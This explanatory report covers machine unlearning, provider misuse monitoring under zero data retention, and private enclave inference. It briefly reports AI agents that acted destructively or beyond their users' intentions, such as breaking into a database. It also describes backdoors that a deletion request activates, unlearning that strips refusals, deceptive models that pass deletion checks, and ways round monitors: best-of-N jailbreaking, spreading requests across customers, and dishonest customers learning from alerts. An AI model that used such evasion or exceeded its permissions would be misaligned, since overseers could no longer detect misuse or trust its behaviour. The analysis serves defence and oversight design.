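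Compression can undo unlearning without any attack. Developers often store weights with fewer digits to make a model cheaper to run. If unlearning changes a weight from 0.83 to 0.79 and the developer then rounds to one decimal place, both values become 0.8 and the change disappears. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) explains that when this happens to many edited weights, the compressed model can behave more like the original. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) notes that compression can weaken forgetting more than it harms general usefulness, and proposes a method whose edits survive compression better.

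Even rounding weights to the ordinary 16-bit format in which developers release many models can erase changes smaller than about 0.2% to 0.4% of a weight's value. In Proud and Fram's early Perl experiments, unlearning reduced the probability of correct programs, but the reduction was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved 16-bit models than in the high-precision versions used during training. Rounding can also hide recovery. After the gentlest retraining attack, 82% of the regained Perl ability disappeared at 16 bits, although nearly all of the gains from stronger attacks remained. An auditor should therefore test the version that users will receive.

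In Hu and colleagues' experiments, compression was much less effective at recovering personal details. It recovered little on its own, and examining the model's probabilities worked far better. An auditor who tested only with compression could wrongly conclude that a person's data was gone.

### Why the final weights cannot prove removal

A developer can retrain a model honestly and still be unable to prove it from the resulting model. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows that different datasets can lead to the same weights, because each training step uses only the average gradient of a batch. Suppose three records have gradients of 2, 4 and 6, and the person behind the third asks for its deletion. The average is 4, but a batch of other records with gradients of 3, 4 and 5 has the same average and changes the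 weights in the same way. A dishonest developer could leave the model unchanged and claim to have used the second batch.

Tests of a model's outputs are easier to fool than tests of its internal activations. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) built image classifiers that gave the answers a verifier would expect after deletion, although the layers that had learned from the deleted images were unchanged. The deception succeeded in about 97% of trials. The researchers then designed a verifier that compares the model's internal activations before and after the claimed deletion, using both the deleted images and similar images that were meant to be kept. It correctly judged 98.9% of requests to remove a whole class and 94.9% of requests to remove individual images, and it rejected more than 99% of the deceptive models.

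This verifier needs the original model, the deleted images and a trustworthy way to read activations from both models. Verifying an erasure therefore requires the data that was supposed to be erased. Zhou and colleagues tested the verifier only on image classifiers, so its accuracy on language models is unknown.

A record of the training process offers another kind of evidence. The log that Thudi and colleagues describe contains checkpoints, the batch used at each step, and the rule for updating the weights. A verifier repeats a step from one checkpoint and checks that the result is close to the next, allowing for slight variations in how computers do arithmetic. A successful check shows that the claimed training could have produced the model, but a developer can still forge the log by substituting batches that produce nearly the same updates. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a developer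 can prove at most that it ran a particular unlearning algorithm designed for outside scrutiny.

Binding records made before a dispute would make forgery harder. In *zkUnlearner* (2025), the data owners and the developer make cryptographic commitments to the datasets and the model, so nobody can replace them later without being detected. A zero-knowledge proof can then show that the developer followed the agreed procedure, but *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (2025) warns that such proofs are large and slow for big models.

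Deletion also damages the log, because a verifier cannot repeat a step without every record in its batch. Training on 50,000 records in batches of 100, with 100 passes through the data, takes 50,000 steps. Deleting one record leaves gaps in 100 of those steps, or 0.2%. Deleting 750 records at random leaves gaps in about 78% of them.

### Lost evidence and hostile requests

A deleted record may be the evidence an investigator needs. Suppose a medical AI assistant recommends a dangerous dose in March, and in April its developer deletes a set of documents, including the source of the mistake, and makes the model unlearn them. An investigator who arrives in May cannot reproduce the fault in the current model or retrain with and without the documents to find the cause. Without further records, the investigator also cannot tell whether the developer had a good reason to delete the documents or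 used a privacy request to hide the problem.

People can also abuse the right to ask for deletion. Di, Douglas and colleagues, in *Hidden Poison*, describe an attacker who contributes both poisoned records and others that cancel their effect. The model passes its safety tests. The attacker then asks the developer to delete the cancelling records, which activates the poison. Exact unlearning doesn't prevent this, because a model retrained without the cancelling records learns from the poisoned ones with nothing to counteract them. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) studied a backdoor of this kind and traced its activation mainly to the removal of those particular records, rather than to general damage from unlearning.

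Other attacks slow unlearning down or make the model worse. *Hard to Forget* (2021) shows that an attacker can contribute data that will later be slow to unlearn. *FIT to Forget* (2026) describes a rapid series of unlearning requests that forces repeated updates until a language model loses much of its usefulness. Unlearning can also do harm by accident. According to *Confess What You Know* (2026), trying to unlearn facts that a language model had hardly memorised can still change its weights a lot and make it worse at unrelated tasks.

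Developers can block some malicious unlearning requests by checking that the submitted data was in the training set, but this does not stop an attacker who contributed that data. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) notes that inspecting the data may not reveal a carefully designed attack. It proposes that people name only what they want the model to forget and that the provider assemble the examples. This takes away much of the attacker's control and requires people to hand over less data. Most research on malicious requests has concerned models other than language models. *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning* (2026) presents an attack on a reasoning model's written steps and final answers, and reports finding no earlier work on such attacks against language models.

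### Poison that survives deletion

Unlearning could also help overseers by removing poisoned data after someone discovers it. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) gave eight unlearning methods the complete list of poisoned records and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. They tested the methods on an image classifier and the 355-million-weight version of GPT-2. No method removed every kind of poison as well as retraining did.

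Some unlearning methods came close to matching retraining on particular attacks. Poisoning 1,250 of an image classifier's 50,000 training images to reduce its overall accuracy brought accuracy down to 69.6%. Further training on clean data raised it to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% after retraining from scratch. But the same method usually failed against poison aimed at specific images. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poison moves the weights further than ordinary records do, and in directions that training on clean data does not correct.

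Most of the unlearning methods looked successful under standard membership inference tests. The researchers got a different result when they added faint random patterns to some training examples, used the methods to remove those examples, and checked whether the model still responded to the patterns. An auditor could use such marked records as a routine test. The test needs only one training run, whereas stronger membership tests can require hundreds of models, and the marked records do not have to describe real people.

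Retraining works only if the developer has found all the poisoned records, because, as Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion*, the new model will learn the same trigger from any that remain. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) gives more encouraging evidence from language models, finding that unlearning one backdoor can suppress others. It proposes that developers plant and remove harmless backdoors of their own to weaken unknown ones, but an attacker might design a backdoor that differs enough to survive.

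### Changes to refusals and to accuracy for groups

Unlearning in one area can affect safety behaviour in another. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) used unlearning to stop two open language models from refusing requests that threaten public safety, then measured the models' refusals on other topics. To repair the effects on those topics, they combined unlearning with training on examples of refusals from the same topics.

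| Percentage refused | Mistral-7B: before | After | Repaired | Qwen-7B: before | After | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public safety (the target) | 94 | 37 | 41 | 98 | 18 | 16 |
| Cybersecurity | 67 | 10 | 70 | 93 | 13 | 55 |
| Bias | 97 | 40 | 57 | 100 | 62 | 70 |
| Privacy | 28 | 10 | 18 | 32 | 25 | 25 |

Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by only about one point for Mistral and by 0.2 for Qwen, so an overseer who repeated only a capability test would have missed the change. The effect depended on the topic. When the researchers removed refusals about cybersecurity instead, Qwen's refusals on public safety fell only from 98% to 91%.

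These experiments were designed to remove refusals, so they do not show that erasing someone's address makes a model less safe. But Mushtaq and colleagues used negative preference optimisation, one of the methods that Hu and colleagues applied to personal data, so it is worth testing whether erasing personal data has that effect.

Deletion requests may also come disproportionately from certain groups. Orsingher, De Min and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Under Imbalance*, give the example that if many wealthy older people ask a developer to delete their data, the model may start to associate age with low wealth. They built a test with 4,000 fictitious people and measured how much a model's predictions about new people differed between groups. On a scale where zero means no difference, a leading unlearning method scored 25.2, and their own method, which corrects for imbalance, scored 6.4.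 Exact retraining could cause similar bias, because the remaining data would also be unbalanced.

The evidence is strongest for suppressed information and lost refusals, which researchers have measured in modern open language models with seven or eight billion weights. The bias results come from models that process both images and text, and Pawelczyk and colleagues' findings on data poisoning come from much older and smaller models. How often these effects occur in the largest commercial models is unknown.

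### What to keep after an erasure

Repeating safety tests is the remedy that intrudes least on privacy. After each batch of deletions, a developer can test the version it plans to release for refusals across many topics, accuracy by group and responses to known triggers. It can run these tests without the erased data, but it needs Anna's details to check whether they are gone, so it should run that check before destroying its last copy of her file and keep only the scores. Handling requests in batches makes thorough testing practical, but people then wait longer for their data to be removed.

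A deletion log can record the date of each batch, the number and type of records, the unlearning method, the model versions affected and the test results. An investigator could use it to see that the dangerous dose advice disappeared just after the April deletion. The log should not contain names, because a list of people who asked a company to delete their data is itself sensitive. For agents, the log also needs to cover stored memories and notes derived from them. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes removal across several independent agents as an unsolved problem.

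A data manifest lists a cryptographic hash, or short digital fingerprint, for every training record. If the developer publishes a fingerprint of the whole list before training, it cannot later substitute a different dataset. The manifest does not contain the records, but simple hashes make personal details easy to guess. The Canadian postcode format allows at most 17.6 million combinations, so a computer can quickly hash them all and look for a match. Adding a long secret random number to each record before hashing prevents this. When someone asks for erasure, the developer can destroy both the record and its number. The manifest still shows that the developer removed something, but nobody can use it to test guesses about what the record contained.

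Earlier checkpoints are the most useful evidence because they let an investigator reproduce an old fault and compare activations before and after deletion, as Zhou and colleagues' verifier does. They are also the hardest to justify keeping, since they may still contain what the person wanted erased. *Hard to Forget* cites an argument by Veale, Binns and Edwards that the law could treat some models as personal data. Comparing two versions can also reveal what changed between them, and *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (2024) lists several attacks that infer or reconstruct deleted data.

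A developer could reduce this risk by encrypting the old checkpoint, splitting the key with an independent body, and setting a date to destroy the checkpoint. They could agree to open it only for a specific investigation, ideally inside an enclave that releases test results but never the weights. Keeping the checkpoint still delays full erasure, so it is easier to defend after a serious incident than as a routine response to every request. SISA avoids part of the problem because the checkpoints saved before Anna's slice contain nothing from her file, so the hospital can keep them without affecting her erasure. If the developer has removed a dangerous capability instead of personal data, the main risk of keeping the old checkpoint is theft, and whether to keep it depends on how well the developer can secure it.

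## Misuse monitoring when prompts and responses are not kept

Most of the evidence of how people use a deployed AI model is in their prompts and its responses, and many business customers want the provider to keep neither. During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI publicly disagreed about whether a provider can detect serious misuse without storing those records. Both now offer systems in which the customer stores the text and automated software scans it.

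### Ordinary logs and zero data retention

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days for most features of its API, the interface that companies use to build its models into their own software. The logs may contain prompts, responses and the outputs of classifiers, programs that score text for signs of harm. OpenAI keeps logs longer if the law requires it or if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people.

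OpenAI lets approved customers choose zero data retention (ZDR), under which classifiers screen each request and OpenAI then discards the text. However, a cache may hold an encrypted intermediate form of a prompt for up to 24 hours on the machine that processed it, and the response to a background request stays on disk for about ten minutes. Some features, such as stored files and fine-tuning, are not eligible for ZDR. Customers with ZDR also take on responsibility for making sure their own users follow OpenAI's rules.

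Anthropic offers similar agreements for eligible APIs, for products that run on a business customer's API key, and for enterprise use of Claude Code, its programming agent.

Under zero data retention (ZDR), classifiers can usually still check a whole conversation, because the customer's software resends the earlier part with each new message. However, they can't link activity across separate conversations, across accounts, or from one week to the next.

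### What linked requests can reveal

Suppose that one user in 100,000 is an attacker, and that an attacker is 1.5 times as likely as an honest user to send a certain kind of request, such as a question about how a firewall records connections. If the requests are independent, each one multiplies the odds that the user is an attacker by 1.5. After n requests,

odds = (1 / 99,999) × 1.5ⁿ

| Linked requests | Factor 1.5ⁿ | Probability that the user is an attacker |
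|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.0015% |
| 10 | 58 | 0.06% |
| 20 | 3,325 | 3.2% |
| 30 | 191,751 | 66% |
| 40 | 11 million | 99% |

If the provider screens each request separately and keeps nothing, it assesses each of the 30 as if it were the first. The probability that the user is an attacker stays at 0.0015%, so the provider has no reason to act. But if a request is openly harmful, and attackers are a million times as likely as honest users to send it, that single request raises the probability to 91%. Screening requests one at a time works well in that case.

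Independence is a strong assumption. It means that once we know whether a user is an attacker, one request gives no further clue to the next. A security consultant who spends a week on a client's firewall breaks this assumption, because her 30 questions all come from the same job and together amount to little more than one piece of evidence. A common approximation replaces n with a smaller, effective number of requests:

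n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the suspicion scores of two requests from the same user, measured separately among attackers and among honest users.

| Correlation ρ | Effective number of requests out of 30 | Probability that the user is an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 66% |
| 0.01 | 23 | 11% |
| 0.05 | 12 | 0.14% |
| 0.1 | 8 | 0.02% |

At ρ = 0.1, any number of requests counts for at most ten independent ones, so the probability never exceeds 0.06%. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a measurement of this correlation, so linking weakly suspicious requests could help a lot or hardly at all.

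Dependence between signals can also make them stronger evidence together than they would be if they were independent. Axios quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software and later, in another conversation, about remote access or what security tools can detect. Suppose an attacker is 1.5 times as likely as an honest user to ask each question. If one attacker in 100 asks both about the same company, but only one honest user in 100,000 does, the pair multiplies the odds that the user is an attacker by 1,000, compared with 2.25 if the questions were independent.

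How much a provider must store depends on the pattern it is trying to detect. The calculation for 30 independent requests requires storing only one running number per user. For best-of-N jailbreaking, a count of blocked attempts may be enough. If each variation of the forbidden request has a 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who sends 300 has a 95% chance of success. Suspending the account after ten blocked attempts lowers that chance to about 10%, at least for an attacker who stays on one account.

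Houze's example requires more, because the software must recognise that both conversations concern the same company. Stored text also lets an investigator who learns of a new attack method look for earlier uses of it. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that no system can detect behaviour over time unless it retains something over time.

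### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of prompts and responses for its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic offers Mythos only to approved partners. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the requirement applies on every platform that offers these models. It overrode zero data retention (ZDR) for businesses that wanted the new models, including those that bought access through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Consumers saw no change because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

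Automated systems check the stored text, and Anthropic deletes it after 30 days unless the systems flagged it or the law requires keeping it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years under its general policy.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives the company's fullest reasons for keeping records. Over several months, it had seen attempted misuse ranging from fraud to cyberattacks in which agents acted destructively on their own. Some attackers used credentials stolen from business customers, which is hard for a provider to detect without watching for unusual traffic. Anthropic argued that it needed to compare records across time because the most sophisticated misuse involved many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts. It also said that it had never trained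 on business customers' data without explicit permission.

*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation from Anthropic's September threat intelligence report that targeted roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. The case is good evidence that serious attacks span many sessions. To judge how much retention helps, an outsider would also need to know how many such attacks Anthropic catches with stored text but would miss without it.

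### Objections and rival designs

Many businesses declined to use Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storing proprietary data violated privacy frameworks and the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. This overstates the law, because the GDPR allows an organisation to store personal data if it has a lawful basis and keeps the data no longer than necessary. But a hospital or law firm may have promised its patients or clients that no other company will hold their records.

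The rule was meant to improve misuse monitoring, but it also deprived the public of an independent evaluation of Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of AI reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on the model because that would have exposed its private questions to Anthropic.

In an August risk report, Anthropic wrote that its retention rule would be unpopular and could harm its business if competitors did not follow, but that it considered retention essential for detecting attacks that span many requests. OpenAI instead previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August, a system meant to find patterns across related requests while preserving zero data retention (ZDR). The next day, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic would soften its rule.

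Anthropic announced its alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September, together with Claude Fable 5.1. It had designed the system with more than 100 customers, including large American banks. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reported the start of a public beta on 24 November. OpenAI, which had been testing Private Safety Processing with early customers, had meanwhile listed it in its documentation as a retention option, with an implementation guide and a technical white paper.

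In the interim, Anthropic let eligible customers use the Fable models with ordinary ZDR, and it notifies the organisations that qualify. Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that this exception applies to a customer's own internal business applications and that Anthropic can withdraw it in response to misuse. Classifiers still screen each request. Anthropic had described retention as essential only weeks earlier, so it evidently judged that it could tolerate the gap for selected customers for a limited time. The 30-day rule still applies to everyone else, and it also covers Fable 5.2, which Anthropic added to the list in November.

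### Scanning records that the customer holds

Suppose an employee of a bank uses Claude under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The data take this path:

1. Classifiers screen the employee's request as usual, and Claude answers it.
2. The system writes the prompt and response to the bank's own cloud storage. After the transfer, neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy.
3. Automated software reads a rolling window of the bank's records. It looks for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, for stolen credentials, and for agents that exceed their users' intentions, for instance by exploiting a flaw to get into an internal database.
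4. When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a report called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or responses.
5. The bank's security staff retrieve the report, open the records it concerns and decide what to do.

OpenAI's system works similarly but also alerts OpenAI. The bank would receive the full alert, and OpenAI would learn its category and severity. OpenAI can use this information to decide whether to restrict the account. If the bank objects, it can share the relevant text in an appeal.

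| | Anthropic's default for Fable 5 and later | OpenAI's ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of stored text | Anthropic or the cloud company | Customer's infrastructure | Customer's cloud account |
| Control of encryption keys | Customer control optional for eligible organisations | Customer | Customer |
| Access to the text on the provider's side | Software, and approved staff after a flag | Software only | Software only |
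| Recipient of alerts | Anthropic | Customer in full, OpenAI by category and severity | Customer |
| Investigator | Anthropic | Customer | Customer |

OpenAI has also described a version in which it stores the text itself, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. In Anthropic's system, customers can switch on the separate storage, the keys and the fully automated review individually.

The provider's software can still read text encrypted with customer-held keys, because a classifier must decrypt text to analyse it. In OpenAI's general system for such keys, the customer registers its own key service and authorises OpenAI's systems to use it. This lets the customer turn off access and may also give it a record of use, but it does not prove what the software does with the text while access is on. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* observed in September that neither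 company had explained this step in detail or published an independent audit of its design.

A customer could get stronger proof if the scanning software ran in an enclave and the hardware attested to its code. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues for such methods in a conference talk. Tetali acknowledges in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that they leave difficulties with appeals, incidents and software updates. An appeal may require someone to read the text, and each update changes the code that customers have agreed to trust.

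Who runs the scanner also varies. When customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or a service managed by Google, the cloud company runs the safeguards and all the data stay in its environment, so it takes over part of Anthropic's oversight role.

Accounts differ on how long customers must keep the text under Anthropic's system. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* says the period is still 30 days, while The Stack reports that customers store the data under their own retention policies. The length matters for slow attacks. If an attacker sends one request a day from the earlier example of 30, a 30-day window contains all of them. A seven-day window contains only seven, which leaves the probability of an attack at 0.02% even if the requests are independent.

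### OpenAI's fallback modes

OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from particular customers for particular models, after giving them written notice. It then uses one of two modes.

Under Private Retention, formerly called Eyes Off, OpenAI keeps the customer's content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages. Automated systems can analyse flagged content and a sample of other requests, but OpenAI's staff cannot review the text unless the law requires it.

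OpenAI can go further and impose Safety Retention when reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent activity that poses a severe risk. Its staff may then read content that classifiers have flagged as possibly violating its rules or the customer's agreement. Retention of other content does not change.

Safety Retention is meant for the times when automated alerts are not enough. It is a measured response because it exposes only flagged text from customers already under suspicion. Its weakness is timing. Advance written notice protects honest customers from a secret change of terms, but it also gives dishonest ones time to stop or move to another provider. Safety Retention also covers only future requests, so the text that first raised suspicion may exist only in the customer's own storage.

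Images of child sexual abuse are an exception in every mode. OpenAI scans images and files when a customer submits them, and if a classifier detects possible abuse material, the company keeps the image for manual review, even under ZDR. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that American law requires OpenAI to report such material. The same article says the new system does not cover the consumer versions of ChatGPT, since ZDR never applied to them.

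### Attackers who control the records

Anthropic says Enterprise Frontier Safeguards gives customers the same privacy as zero data retention (ZDR) "while still being state-of-the-art at preventing adversarial use". Whether this is true depends largely on who the attacker is.

The system suits cases where an outsider has stolen a bank's credentials. The bank wants to catch the intruder, and its security staff know which employees work at night and which projects involve sensitive code. They can probably judge an alert better than a reviewer at Anthropic. They are also well placed to deal with an employee who misuses the model, because banks already monitor their staff for such behaviour.

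It works much less well when the customer is dishonest. If a front company signs up to run cyberattacks, the attackers receive the alerts and can ignore them and use them to learn which behaviour the software detects. In its September announcement, Anthropic did not specify what information, if any, it receives when its software flags a customer. OpenAI's design is stronger on this point because OpenAI learns the category and severity of the alert and can suspend the account without the customer's help.

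A dishonest customer may also tamper with the evidence. If the customer withdraws the key or empties the store, the provider can notice and cut off access, but removing a few incriminating records is harder to detect. The provider could keep a salted fingerprint of each record, as in a data manifest, so that software could check the store for missing records. Neither company mentioned such a check when it announced its system.

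Vetting reduces this risk. OpenAI approves each ZDR customer, and a criminal group would have trouble passing itself off as a large bank. Vetting is weaker when the customer is a software company with thousands of users. Anthropic allows some companies that build products on Claude to extend the temporary ZDR option to their business customers, so the party that wants to avoid monitoring may be a customer of the company Anthropic vetted, rather than the company itself.

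### Patterns across several customers

Suppose an attacker has stolen credentials from three companies and sends ten of the 30 requests through each. Based on any one company's records, the estimated probability of an attack reaches only 0.06%, which is too low to trigger an alert. Someone who could read all three sets of records and recognise the same attacker in them would estimate the probability at 66%.

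Anthropic's original case for retention relied on comparing records across accounts. A provider with all the logs in one place can look for the same wording, target or network address in different customers' traffic. If the logs are in separate stores under separate keys, software would need permission to compare information between them. Banks that insisted on custody of their own records might not agree to that. The announcements of the two systems describe links between sessions and accounts but do not specify whether these extend from one customer to another. Comparing records would be harder still if different cloud companies ran the safeguards, such as Amazon for one victim and Google for the next.

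OpenAI can at least compare the alerts it receives, and a sudden run of similar alerts from unrelated companies would be informative. But this works only for activity suspicious enough to set off an alert at each company separately. The scanning software could instead release a low-level score for every account, along with a scrambled version of its network address, so that the provider could add up weak signals, but this would also continuously reveal a small amount of information about honest users.

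Even a provider that kept every prompt would see only the activity on its own service. In *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, de Mello Barreto (2025) points out that attackers can move to another model after a ban or use several models at once. He suggests a central system in which developers report incidents to warn one another. These reports could describe the methods and technical signs of an attack without including users' conversations.

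### Alarms that the provider cannot check

A hypothetical monitor covers a million users, ten of whom are attackers. It catches nine of the attackers and wrongly flags one honest user in 1,000, so it produces about 1,009 alerts, of which fewer than 1% are correct. For half its alerts to be correct, it could wrongly flag no more than about one honest user in 111,000.

When the provider holds the text, its reviewers can read the flagged conversations and dismiss the false alarms. If customers hold it instead, each of the 500 companies receives about two alerts, and almost all of the companies investigate only false ones. After a few false alarms, staff may stop paying attention. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* warns security managers that they will have to provide the staff to handle alerts. A large bank has people for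 this, but a small clinic may not. Gogia says this shifts the burden of investigation to the customer, who is in charge of the case, while under OpenAI's design the provider is in charge of the alert.

OpenAI also has to decide what to do with an alert whose text it cannot read. If it suspended every flagged account in the example, it would cut off about 1,000 honest users to stop nine attackers. If it waits for customers to volunteer the text, it may hear only from honest companies. Professional secrecy will forbid some honest customers to share the conversation.

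Without the text, the monitor is also harder to improve, because developers normally study false alarms and missed attacks to find out where a classifier goes wrong. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not use the data in customers' stores to train models or classifiers. This promise is important for privacy, but it removes the most realistic examples. Research on misbehaving agents has the same problem. If Claude breaks into a database that its user never asked it to touch, the customer can repair the database, but only Anthropic can change the model, and it needs to know what led up to the action.

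Customers could supply some of the missing information without sharing any text. After investigating an alert, they could report whether it was correct and choose a reason from a fixed list. The provider could then calculate the share of its alerts that are false. The provider still would not know how many attacks the monitor misses, because nobody investigates an attack that triggers no alert.

Simulated attacks could measure how much misuse a monitor detects. With the consent of a few customers, testers would run the attacks in isolated accounts, using invented data, and count how many the monitor detected. If it detected 90 out of 100, the estimated detection rate would be 90%, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. Testers could then compare detection rates by running the same attacks under ordinary zero data retention (ZDR), with 30-day logs held by the provider, and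 with customer-held records. They should include slow attacks and attacks spread over several customers, for which the rates are most likely to differ.

Neither company appears to have published detection or false-alarm rates for its system, and as of September neither had disclosed the specific criteria its software uses to classify behaviour as unsafe. There is therefore no public test of the claim that customer-held records preserve all the safety benefits of retention, or of Anthropic's earlier claim that retention was essential.

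### The risks of keeping prompts

Prompts often contain material that attackers would want. Obsidian Security's *Incident Watch* describes a researcher who collected 143,000 publicly accessible chatbot conversations from several providers. The conversations contained identifiers for Amazon cloud keys and an access token for Replicate, a service that runs AI models. The incident illustrates what a thief might find in providers' abuse logs, but it is not evidence that providers protect those logs badly, because the conversations came from links for sharing chats.

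A court can also prevent a provider from deleting text on schedule. In 2025, a court hearing a copyright suit by *The New York Times* ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including conversations users had erased. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention (ZDR) because it had never stored their data. A promise to delete text after 30 days is therefore weaker than a promise not to store it, even if the company intends to keep its promise.

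Human review also carries risks. A provider that has not published its definition of unsafe behaviour can change that definition, and customers may not know when a legitimate question about a disease or a software flaw will lead a reviewer to read their conversation. If these risks drive customers to run models on their own computers, the provider loses even the screening that ZDR allows.

Moving the records to customers reduces some of these risks and adds others. A break-in at one bank would expose only that bank's conversations, whereas a break-in at a central log might expose those of thousands of companies. But ordinary ZDR doesn't require anyone to store records. A customer that used to keep no prompts now has a collection to protect, and some customers will protect it less well than a large provider would. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* adds that neither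 company had addressed whether a court could reach the records on customers' servers in a suit against the AI company.

### Legal limits on monitoring

American law gives companies considerable freedom to monitor their services. De Mello Barreto explains that the Electronic Communications Privacy Act restricts access to users' communications but has exceptions for consent, the ordinary course of business, and protecting the provider's rights and property. The Act also lets a provider disclose communications to the authorities in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. Providers usually rely on their privacy policies to establish consent, though lawyers often question whether the policies are sufficient.

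A government that orders monitoring faces stricter limits. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government, not by private companies, but a company's search can count as the government's if officials encourage it or take part in it enough. The law on child sexual abuse material avoids this problem by requiring companies to report what they find but not to search for it. A federal appeals court upheld this arrangement, reasoning that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching".

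A similar duty to report dangerous uses of AI could discourage companies from monitoring, because a company that looks for less will find less to report. De Mello Barreto compares this with encrypted messaging. Meta reports abuse material that it finds on public Facebook feeds but cannot read messages on WhatsApp. Keeping records with customers would cause a milder form of the same problem. Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI could report that software had flagged an account for a severe risk, but investigators would have to get the conversation from the customer.

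Lawmakers could instead require providers or customers to keep records. The nearest precedent is the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which makes banks record customers' identities and transactions. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1974, partly because the government needed legal process to see the records and the requirements covered specific kinds of transactions. Conversations with an AI system can expose far more than a bank statement. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court gave constitutional protection to location records held by phone companies, and courts have since considered how revealing a type of data is, how much it covers and whether people can avoid producing it. A rule that forced providers to keep everyone's conversations might fail on these grounds.

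De Mello Barreto suggests limits that would make such a rule easier to defend. Software would scan only for defined signs of catastrophic misuse, providers would not pass on conversations in bulk, and records would expire unless a warrant preserved them. Police could not use the records for lesser crimes, an independent board would watch for gradual expansion, and people could sue over improper access. Anthropic and OpenAI have adopted versions of the first two limits for business customers on their new systems, though no law requires them to. A company can also change its terms after giving notice, as Anthropic did in June.

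## Inference on data the provider cannot read

Under zero data retention, the provider's software still reads every request. A customer who doesn't want to rely on that software can use a model that runs in an enclave, on homomorphically encrypted input, or on their own hardware. Each option leaves the provider less to monitor.

| | Enclave | Homomorphic encryption | User's own hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
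| Account | Visible, unless the system uses anonymous credentials | Visible, unless the system uses anonymous credentials | Not visible |
| Volume and timing | Visible as encrypted traffic | Visible as encrypted traffic | Not visible |
| Refusing a harmful request | A classifier can do this inside the enclave | Possible in principle, but very slow | Only if the user leaves the safeguards in place |
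| Alerting the provider | Possible if the attested code allows it | Requires the user's decryption key | No |
| Linking separate conversations | Only if the enclave keeps encrypted records | Only under encryption, with the same limits | Only the user can do this |

### An enclave request, step by step

Meta's Private Processing runs AI features for WhatsApp, such as summaries of unread messages. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper that the company updated in October 2026, describes how a request travels:

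1. The user's phone obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that it is running a genuine copy of WhatsApp without identifying the user.
2. The phone contacts Meta through a relay run by another company, Fastly, which hides the phone's network address. Meta's equipment then picks an enclave without knowing who the user is.
3. The phone sends a fresh random number. The enclave creates a public and a private key, and its processor signs a report that covers the random number, the public key and fingerprints of the software.
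4. The phone checks the signature against a root key from AMD, which makes the processor, and checks that a log kept by Cloudflare includes the software. If a check fails, the phone sends no messages.
5. The phone and the enclave agree on a temporary encryption key that nobody else holds.
6. The enclave decrypts the request and passes it to one or more models, which run in enclaves that have gone through similar checks.
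7. The enclave encrypts the answer for the phone and keeps no copy. When the user sends another message, the phone sends the earlier conversation again.

The random number in step 3 prevents an impostor from replaying an old report, and including the public key stops them from pairing a genuine enclave's report with a different key. Attestation proves which software is running, but someone still has to examine that software to find out whether it leaks data. The enclave also gives no proof that it has erased a message, but researchers can check that its software has no way to store one.

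Meta can still observe requests for credentials, encrypted traffic, the load on its machines and a few approved types of technical log. For some features, the phone connects directly to an enclave that Meta assigns, which may reveal the phone's network address. Readable text can also leave the enclave when the model searches the web. For each prompt, the model can send Meta up to five queries of 100 characters each, without the user's identity. Users can switch this off.

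### What Apple, Meta and Google publish about misuse

| System | Hardware | What outsiders can examine | What the company has published about misuse by users |
|---|---|---|---|
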